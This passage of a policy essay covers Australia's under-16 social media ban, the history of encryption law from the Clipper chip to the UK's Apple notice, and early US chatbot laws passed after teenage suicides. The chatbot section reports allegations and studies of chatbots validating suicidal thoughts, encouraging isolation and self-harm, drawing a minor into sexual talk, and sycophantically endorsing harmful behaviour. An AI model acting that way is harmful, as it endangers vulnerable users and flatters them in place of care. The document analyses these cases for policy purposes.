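Parliament passed the bill on 29 November 2024, about a week after ministers introduced it, and gave the public a single day to make submissions. Platforms had about a year to prepare, and since 10 December 2025 they have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, applies the law to Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Kick and Twitch. A company can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but the law does not penalise children or their parents.

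### Five million accounts and about 200,000 children

Companies shut millions of children's accounts. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* covers only the first half of December, and by July 2026 the total had reached 5 million. Meta (2026) reported shutting more than 750,000 accounts on Facebook and Instagram by the end of June.

The number of children without accounts changed much less. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed parents and children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect, and about 1,000 of them again three months later. The last three rows of the table cover attitudes and what parents know.

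| Survey measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

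Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so the fall in the first row means that about 200,000 fewer children have accounts. That is at most one child for every 20 accounts closed. Many children had accounts on several platforms, and some of the closed accounts were probably duplicates, long abandoned, or quickly replaced. The survey may miss part of the fall, because Meta had closed over 500,000 accounts before the law took effect. Even so, the number of accounts closed is a poor measure of how many children have left.

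Most children who kept their accounts did so with little effort. Half of those who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over. Some platforms let children retry the same age test until they passed, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the regulator's first compliance report.

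A smaller independent study by the University of Newcastle in Australia, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, found the same pattern. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the law began. Between 15 and 19 per cent had used a fake account, and between 9 and 29 per cent had used someone else's. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. The law does not apply to the oldest group, so they provide a rough comparison. If use among 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have risen in the same way, the law may have held it down a little, but the groups are too small to be sure.

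### Early effects and the government's response

Most children told eSafety that the law had made no difference to them, and they reported little or no change in their wellbeing. Three months is too short to expect much change, particularly when most of the children who had accounts kept them. The survey also had no comparison group of children not covered by the law, so it cannot separate the law's effects from those of other changes over the summer.

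Supporters of an age limit say that parents let their children use social media because other parents do, and both parents and children now see its use as somewhat less universal. But the share of parents who did not know that their child was using social media rose by ten percentage points, with the increase occurring only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. Children may be hiding their use, or parents may assume that the law has dealt with the problem. Either way, the law may have weakened the parental supervision that Thierer would prefer to a ban. Children also reported using messaging apps and online games more often.

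Ministers blamed the companies for the poor results. In June 2026 they proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said, "there are still too many children on social media" (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). By October the regulator was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). To win, it must prove that a company failed to take reasonable steps, which is harder than showing that children still have accounts.

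The government has likened the limit to a minimum drinking age, which some teenagers also evade. The comparison is partly fair. American game shops did learn to turn most children away, but only after about ten years of regular public tests. Australia has the beginnings of such a system. The regulator's study will follow families for two years, and the government must review the law within two years of its start. Legislators in the comics and video episodes arranged nothing comparable, so Australians should learn much more about what their law did.

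Australia's social media ban may not last that long in its present form. Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, have asked the High Court to overturn it, and the court heard the case in November 2026. Australian courts recognise an implied freedom of political communication, though the country has no First Amendment. The government's lawyers called the burden on political speech modest and listed seven risks to children, including addictive use, lost sleep and suicidal thoughts, according to the Associated Press article *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). Reddit's lawyer called the ban "ill-targeted". The judges will probably take months to decide.

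Other governments have not waited for the ruling or the evidence. In 2025, Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for bans. By February 2026, France, Spain and Greece had said they would pursue them too, before eSafety began its first follow-up survey in March. Britain, Norway and Türkiye have since moved towards similar laws.

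## Encryption: what happens when law weakens a technology?

Parents and newspapers campaigned for Australia's age limit, but the alarm over encryption came from officials. Hardly anyone claimed that encryption corrupted the young. Since the early 1990s, police and intelligence agencies have instead warned that criminals and terrorists will use unbreakable encryption to hide, and have asked for laws that preserve official access to encrypted messages.

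Whether this was a moral panic is disputed. Officials sometimes used the language of one, as when the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) warned that encryption could serve "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals". But the episode fits Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria badly. There was little consensus, since about 80 per cent of Americans in a Time/CNN poll that year opposed the government's plan once pollsters had explained it. Nor has the alarm been volatile, because officials have repeated it for more than thirty years. The two sides still argue about whether it is disproportionate, and the police have never produced a reliable count of the cases they lose to encryption.

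### Keys, escrow and the Clipper chip

Encryption depends on a secret number, the key, which the reader needs to unscramble the message. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so a code's strength depends partly on the key's length. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities (2<sup>40</sup>), which a roomful of computers could search in the mid-1990s. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, far too many for any computer to search.

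Under key escrow, someone other than the users keeps a copy of the key. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed this for telephone calls, using a device called the Clipper chip. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary programme that would improve privacy "while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement".

Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other at the Treasury. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call in an encrypted packet. Agents with a court order could collect both halves, open the packet and listen. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that this method would have worked however strong the encryption was.

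In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in Clipper. A receiving chip would not work unless the packet passed a test, but the test was only 16 bits long. A random packet would pass about once in 65,536 tries (2<sup>16</sup>), so a user could find a fake one in less than an hour. The flaw would let two people use Clipper to hold a conversation that the police could not unscramble. Blaze told The New York Times (1994) that it would not let an outsider break into a conversation.

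NIST (1994) replied that the design still met its basic objective and that private users could choose whether to use it. NIST was partly right, since few criminals would go to such trouble. But the voluntary scheme had a worse problem, because a drug dealer who knew that the government kept the keys could buy something else, and the administration said it had no plans to ban other products. Few customers wanted Clipper, and by 1996 the government had given up on it.

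### How the export limits fell

American law also classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. They could usually get one only for products with 40-bit keys. Web security also uses RSA keys, which have to be much longer to give the same protection. DigiCert's *FREAK* records that the export rules limited these to 512 bits. In August 1995 a French computer scientist, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and two larger machines.

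The rules also covered publication. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed, two to one. The appeals court then withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could do so, which left *Bernstein* a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests.

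Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. The Council's committee included former senior officials of the Justice Department and the National Security Agency, and most members received classified briefings. The committee reported in 1996 that the country would gain more than it lost from wider use of encryption. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States and that the government gradually relax export controls. It also thought the government should test escrow on its own communications before promoting it to others. The committee rejected the common official argument that outsiders would change their minds if they could see the classified material, and said the public could debate the policy properly without it.

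In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export strong encryption to most customers after a review. The Council's report and the court case probably helped, but so did software companies that were losing sales to foreign rivals. The report came three years after the alarm began, when the policy could still change, whereas Orben's cycle predicts that careful advice will come too late to matter.

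Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told the Senate in 1997 that unbreakable encryption would devastate the bureau's ability to fight crime. This did not happen soon after the rules changed, and American courts authorised more than twice as many wiretaps in 2010 as in 1997. But most people still made unencrypted calls in 2010, so Freeh's prediction had hardly been tested. WhatsApp did not finish turning on end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys, for all its users until 2016.

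### Weak codes that outlived the rules

Before a browser and a web server can communicate securely, they must agree on an encryption method that both support. Browsers sold abroad in the 1990s could use only weak encryption, so engineers built a weak "export-grade" mode into web security. When the export rules changed, many administrators left this mode on because it seemed harmless and removing it might have shut out people with old browsers.

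In 2015, two groups of researchers showed that export-grade encryption did harm. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a modern browser and a server could interfere as the two agreed on an encryption method and force them to use the export-grade mode, although both supported stronger encryption. The attacker could then break the weak key and read or alter their traffic. FREAK worked on servers that accepted short RSA keys, and Logjam worked similarly against Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. A third attack, DROWN, used an obsolete 1995 web security protocol that many servers still supported.

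Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) measured exposure to FREAK by scanning the whole internet, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) did the same for Logjam. The figures for DROWN come from *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016).

| Attack | Announced | Exposed servers among those with certificates that browsers trust | Exposed servers among the million most popular domains |
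|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 22% | 25% |

Administrators fixed many servers quickly after FREAK was announced. The share of trusted servers at risk had fallen to 6.5 per cent a week later and to 1.8 per cent after a year. Among the most popular domains, the share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent in the first week. The websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still among those at risk.

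These figures measure exposure, not damage. FREAK worked only against browsers with a particular bug, though several major browsers had one, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either 2015 attack on a large scale. Programmers and administrators share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the old modes. Still, Adrian thinks FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its export rules before engineers designed the web security of the mid-1990s.

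The export rules were supposed to weaken only the encryption that foreigners used. Because everyone's software had to work with the export versions, Americans were exposed too, long after the policy had ended. Shops can change what they sell the day after Parliament or Congress repeals an ordinary restriction, but ending the export rules did not remove the export-grade mode from millions of machines whose owners did not know it was there.

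### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015, a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The FBI seized the work iPhone of one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, which his employer owned, but could not unlock it. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and imposed growing delays between attempts. Without those protections, a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in minutes. On 16 February 2016, the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to help by writing software that would turn these protections off. Apple refused, arguing that such software could open other phones too.

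The case met most of the conditions for passing a law. The attack was sudden and terrible, and the attacker was dead, so searching his phone raised few worries about his rights. A Pew poll that month found that 51 per cent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent thought it should not. In April two senior senators, Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, released a draft bill that would have required companies to hand over readable data when a court ordered it. Kingdon's problem and solution were both present, but the politics were unfavourable, and the bill did not become law. The White House did not back it, technology companies opposed it, and some former intelligence chiefs sided with Apple because they thought strong encryption was better for national security.

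The case had also collapsed. On 21 March the government told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone, and a week later it reported that the phone had been opened. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) reported that the phone contained only work information and nothing about the plot.

The Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, which investigates the department independently, later examined whether FBI officials had misled Congress about their abilities. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) cleared them, finding no evidence that the bureau could open the phone when its director, James Comey, testified that it could not. But it also found that the bureau had not looked everywhere for a way to open it. The FBI had two units with relevant skills, one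 that handled mainly criminal evidence and one that worked on national security with classified techniques. The head of the second unit started asking vendors for help only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the government went to court, although he already knew that one vendor was almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution. At his request, that vendor prioritised the work, and it delivered a method on 16 March.

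The head of the criminal unit told investigators he was frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go forward, and recalled asking his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Amy Hess, then one of the bureau's most senior officials, called the phone the "poster child" for the wider encryption problem and worried that the unit chief had kept quiet about a solution to win in court. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had hidden an existing capability.

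EFF took the review as support for its long-held suspicion that the FBI cared more about a legal precedent than about this phone. The suspicion fits some of the people involved, but the FBI's leaders believed that only Apple could help. The FBI also told the inspector general that the vendor had developed the method on its own and come forward unprompted, which contradicts the second unit chief's testimony.

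The phone was a poor example for both sides. The FBI got into it without a new law and found nothing useful, but one phone is no better evidence about locked phones in general than one death is about headsets.

### What investigators lose

The police have stronger cases. In April 2015 someone shot Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, at her door in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Her family said she kept a diary on her iPhone, but detectives could not unlock the phone. Local police often lack the money and contacts that the FBI had in 2016, when it reportedly paid about $900,000 to get into Farook's phone. A wiretap on an encrypted app shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. In child abuse cases the images and messages can be the crime itself, so records of who contacted whom may not be enough.

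How often this happens is much less clear. The FBI told Congress and the public that it had been unable to open about 7,800 devices in one year. In 2018 the Washington Post reported that the bureau had counted some of them several times and the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The overcount resembles the threat inflation Thierer describes, although the bureau blamed a programming error, and even 1,000 locked devices is a lot.

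Investigators can get evidence in other ways. They can ask companies for backups and for records of who contacted whom, search other people's phones, use informants, or buy tools that exploit flaws in a particular device. In 2020, French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals, and Europol later counted more than 6,500 arrests. The case supports both the officials' claim that serious criminals hide behind encryption and the critics' claim that police can reach them without weakening everyone's phone. But hacking also gives police a reason to keep flaws secret, and the flaws they keep secret go unrepaired.

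### When someone else uses the way in

Anyone with enough computing power could break an export-grade key, whereas only the holder of the right key should be able to open a backdoor, a deliberate means for a third party to read encrypted data. Adrian makes this distinction, though he thinks the history counts against both weak keys and backdoors. Because of this difference, FREAK and Logjam are poor evidence about a well-guarded backdoor, and wiretap systems are a closer comparison.

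In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to make their networks easy to tap under a court order. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies and had probably reached the systems that handle those orders. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed the next month that the hackers had copied some information subject to court orders, along with call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. Something similar happened in Greece in 2004, when unknown intruders switched on the interception software in Vodafone's network and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

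Salt Typhoon's hackers seem to have entered American networks by routes other than the legally required wiretap systems, and they would have stolen call records even without those systems. But the systems did give them a list of people of interest to the police and a tool useful for spying. In December 2024 American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. The FBI preferred what it called "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning encryption that a company can undo when a judge orders it.

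By then Britain was preparing to insist on just that. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Australia passed a comparable law in 2018 but forbade orders that would create a "systemic weakness". In the first years, its agencies reported using voluntary requests instead of compulsory ones. Britain's notice to Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to most iCloud data only on the user's devices. Apple withdrew the option for new British users in February 2025.

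Ministers refused to admit that the notice existed. At first they wanted to keep even the fact of Apple's legal challenge secret, according to Singh and Johnson (2025), the two judges who refused that request. American officials, including the director of national intelligence, objected to the notice, and Britain reportedly withdrew it. A second notice followed, apparently for British users only. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes the end of Apple's first case. A separate claim by campaign groups continued, and in August 2026 *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Apple was challenging the second notice.

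On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the claim that admitting this would harm national security (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, new British users still could not turn on the option (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

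The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or parcel, and that "The online world is no different." It adds that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has long had. The second point is a good one, since Apple holds the keys under its standard settings and has helped the police for years. But a warrant to search one house does not require every other homeowner to leave a key with the builder. So far the order has reduced the security available to law-abiding British customers, and the public cannot tell what the police have gained. However, Martin recalls that officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew about an access scheme. If they were right, the objection that defeated Clipper is weaker for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

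### Scanning messages in Europe

The European Commission proposed in 2022 that authorities should be able to order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, including on encrypted services. Opponents called the plan "chat control". Since end-to-end encrypted messages are unreadable in transit, a search would have to happen on the user's phone, before encryption or after decryption. This method, called client-side scanning, examines the contents of messages without breaking the encryption.

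Encrypted messages now seem likely to be exempt from the EU's Chat Control rules. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have provisionally agreed to leave them out, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The remaining dispute concerns companies that choose to scan unencrypted messages. A temporary law allows them to do so, and its latest extension runs until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The law was originally due to expire in August 2024, but legislators have now extended it twice, so its sunset clause has worked much like the one in Britain's comics law.

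At least nine governments want the permanent law to cover images that investigators have already confirmed, new images, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sex. The Parliament wants searches only for confirmed images and only of particular suspects. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that it also wants searches to require a judge's permission. Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December 2026. On 2 December, Reuter (2026) wrote in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that they still had not settled important points.

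The distinction between confirmed and new material matters because software makes more errors with new material. It is seldom wrong when it compares a picture with a file of confirmed images, but it can only estimate whether a new image shows abuse or a conversation is grooming. Suppose people send a billion messages a day on a service and 1,000 of them involve abuse. Software that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged one innocent message in 1,000 would flag 900 real cases and about a million innocent messages, so roughly one flagged message in 1,100 would involve abuse. Companies can reduce false alarms by waiting for several warnings about the same account before anyone reviews it, but then they miss some children who are being abused.

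Child protection groups answer that searching for grooming could stop abuse before it happens, and France and Hungary have called it a red line. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

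### Chips, model weights and the Clipper comparison

Some opponents of controls on AI hardware compare them with Clipper. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the limits. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described a stronger measure, a chip that works fully only with a current licence. In August 2025, David Reber, the chief security officer of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wrote that Clipper had shown the danger of built-in controls, which create a single weak point that hostile actors can attack.

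Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it wants to sell more chips abroad. But China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and American software firms feared the same suspicion in the 1990s. Reber's comparison fits a remote off switch well, because anyone who stole the means of using it could disable data centres, much as Salt Typhoon's hackers could exploit a wiretap system. The comparison fits a location check less well, because a chip can reveal roughly where it is without giving anyone access to the data it handles.

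Export controls on chips are also easier to enforce than controls on encryption were, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, whereas any competent mathematician, in any country, could write an encryption program. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are more like Bernstein's program, because anyone who has them can copy them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It abandoned the requirement that May, but in June 2026 the government used export controls against AI models again. *Bernstein* may not protect people who publish weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody reads weights to learn what their author thinks.

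The 1990s rules did lasting damage because they changed the product itself, and an AI law could do the same if it required a hidden means of access or a deliberately weakened safeguard. A duty to test a model before release or to report a serious incident adds no weakness to the software for an attacker to exploit.

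## Chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes: the first AI laws made from shocking cases

Officials led the alarm over encryption, but the first American laws on generative AI owe more to parents and teenagers who told legislators what had happened to them. Companion chatbots, AI systems built or used for ongoing personal conversation, became a political issue after several teenagers died by suicide. Sexual deepfakes became one after schoolboys shared fake nude pictures of their classmates. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in spring 2025, and California's governor signed SB 243, on chatbots, that October. Shocking cases prompted both laws, but a fake nude picture plainly injures the girl it shows, while researchers still cannot say how many young people chatbots have harmed.

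### Three deaths, as the families describe them

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, summarises two of the lawsuits. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Her family claims that the bots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her to isolate herself and drew her into sexual conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family.

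Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had confided for months in a Character.AI bot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that it encouraged him when he talked about suicide. According to the ABA Journal, Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle her case on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide that claim. OpenAI has contested the Raines' account, telling the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it.

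Juliana died first, but her case was the last to become public. Garcia sued in October 2024 and the Raines in August 2025. IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* reports that Juliana's parents sued on 16 September 2025, the day Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee. Lawyers and reporters were now looking for chatbot cases, and in the headset example the known toll rose once reporters began to look.

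The senators also heard from researchers, including Prinstein (2025), who testified for the American Psychological Association in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. The association had revised its position on violent games five years earlier.

### How common is the harm?

In a 2025 Pew survey, 64 per cent of American teenagers said they used chatbots, which is about 13 million people aged 13 to 17. If 5 in 100,000 of them died by suicide each year, the rate in the headset example and lower than the true American rate at that age, about 670 teenage chatbot users would die by suicide every year even if chatbots made no difference. A dozen or even a hundred lawsuits over such deaths would therefore be consistent with chatbots harming nobody, or even preventing deaths.

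In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, sent messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent, about 1.2 million, sent messages showing signs of planning suicide. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, since roughly one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year. But if ChatGPT replied dangerously to even one in a hundred of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI also reported that its newest model gave the reply the company wanted in 91 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version.

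The strongest evidence of what chatbots do comes from transcripts and tests. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long use. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 per cent of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10 per cent. The researchers chose people who reported harm, so these percentages cannot be applied to ordinary users, but they show that the failures happened repeatedly and affected more people than the families in court.

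Another team posed as teenagers in a crisis to test 25 popular chatbots, 15 sold as companions and 10 for general use.

| Response to a simulated teenage crisis | General-purpose chatbots | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | more than 80% | 22.2% |
| Recognised the need for professional help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific service | 73.3% | 11.1% |

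The gap suggests that companies can reduce dangerous replies if they try, however many deaths there turn out to be. But most teenagers do not use the worst products. In the Pew survey, 59 per cent used ChatGPT and 9 per cent used Character.AI. A product with a lower failure rate can do more damage if far more people use it.

Experiments provide firmer evidence about causes, but on milder outcomes. Many test sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. A study by Stanford computer scientists, which the California committee cites, found that chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. In another experiment, with 3,000 people, uncritical praise from a chatbot made later conversations with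 humans feel like more work. These experiments do not measure suicide, just as laboratory studies that use noise blasts to test aggression do not measure assault.

Chatbots may also help some people. In small studies, users became less lonely, anxious or depressed over days or weeks. In one trial of chatbots trained to treat mental illness, however, symptoms had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. In the Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, nearly 40 per cent of those who used AI companions said they had used social skills from them in real life, while about a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) stresses that companions are available at any hour and let people express themselves without embarrassment. Both might help a lonely child at night,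 but they might also lead a child in a crisis to talk to a chatbot instead of a parent.

The Joint Commission on Technology and Science concluded that there is little evidence of a causal effect across the population. One difficulty is that companies keep changing their chatbots, unlike violent games on cartridges, which stayed the same. A finding about a chatbot from 2022 may therefore not be true of the same chatbot in 2024.

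### California signs one bill and vetoes another

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and three months before Adam Raine died. The legislature passed it about two weeks after the Raines filed their lawsuit. The Raine case probably made an existing bill harder to oppose, which fits the pattern Birkland described.

SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol that prevents their companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis line. A chatbot must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and the company must take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses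 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Legislators exempted smart speakers and video game characters from the bill at the industry's request, and many child-safety groups withdrew their support. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had opposed the bill, later supported it, saying it would protect children without "an overbroad ban on AI products" (CalMatters, 2025).

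The child-safety groups preferred a second bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or have sexual conversations, with penalties of $25,000 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, hours after he signed SB 243. Newsday reported that the industry had argued AB 1064 would take away AI tutors and programs that could detect early signs of dyslexia. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on "a relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

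Both sides had a point. No company can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful sentence, so a ban on any chatbot "foreseeably capable" of one comes close to a ban on all chatbots for minors. But the bill that survived only partly addresses what happened in the deaths. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT had already referred Adam to help many times. Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human is also unlikely to do much, because research that the California committee quotes finds that users often know this and feel attached anyway. The duty to prevent harmful content comes closer to the families' complaints, but it depends on a protocol that each company writes for itself.

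Companies moved faster than the legislature. OpenAI announced parental controls within about a week of the Raines' lawsuit, and Character.AI announced at the end of October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. This was self-regulation under threat, like the Comics Code and the games ratings, but no outside body yet checks users' ages or chatbots' replies as the FTC once checked game shops. Common Sense Media still rates the main chatbots "high risk" or "unacceptable risk".

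Newsom had promised to work on a stricter bill. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, which had recently been on opposite sides, proposed a joint ballot measure, then paused it after other child-safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature. Legislators used the measure's framework in new bills. On 10 September Newsom signed a package that requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the package also limits chatbot sessions. An April draft of one of the bills had set the default limits for a child at one hour per conversation and two hours a day. California rewrote its chatbot rules within a year, which runs counter to Dickinson's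 worry that statutes stay fixed while technology changes. But companies had to prepare for a second set of rules before anyone knew whether the first had worked.

### Sixteen states and Google's part in the drafting

New York put the first rules on AI companions into its 2025 budget. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order discouraging states from regulating AI, but it made an exception for child safety. In 2026 legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills, and 16 had become law by the end of July. Many of the bills copy SB 243's requirements for disclosures, crisis referrals and break reminders. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes Republican and Democratic states passing similar laws.

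Industry influenced many of these bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with Oregon's newly passed law. All but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots inside another service, which could cover Google's and Meta's chatbots. The bills limited victims' right to sue, in some cases leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. They also applied the rules for children only when a company knew, or was close to certain, that a user was a minor. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona and suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an NPR investigation, reports that companies are trying to write the rules so that some of their main products are exempt.

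The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also criticises the provisions on minors, but its objection is that Hawaii's version could force companies to check users' ages or collect excessive data about their behaviour. The exemption is harder to defend, because a chatbot inside a search engine could escape a duty that a small companion app must meet. The exemption is the clearest support so far for Dickinson's view that large companies shape technical statutes, and public alarm did not prevent it. Child-safety groups fear that legislators will count the problem as solved.

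### Virginia sends its bills for study

Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills in 2026 and passed neither. It sent both to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a research body with two full-time staff. Kira Allmann, the commission's chief policy analyst, explains in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, that this was meant to let legislators consider their options before trying again.

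Allmann consulted campaigners and industry groups and supported legislation. The commission's August report accepts that causation is unproven but argues that extreme harm to some users justifies safeguards, and that legislators waited too long to regulate social media. It also criticises other states' laws because many target chatbots marketed as companions, while people mostly seek comfort from ordinary assistants. In a British survey of teenagers who had used an AI companion, 78 per cent named ChatGPT as the one they preferred. The report recommends rules for all chatbots and for features such as flattery and tricks that prolong a conversation. Companies would report serious incidents to the state, and the commission would review the results after a year.

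A law like this would collect the evidence that arrives too late in Orben's cycle. But the delay leaves Virginia without a chatbot law of its own until at least 2027, and if the families are right about the danger, children there will be exposed to it in the meantime.

### Congress and the courts

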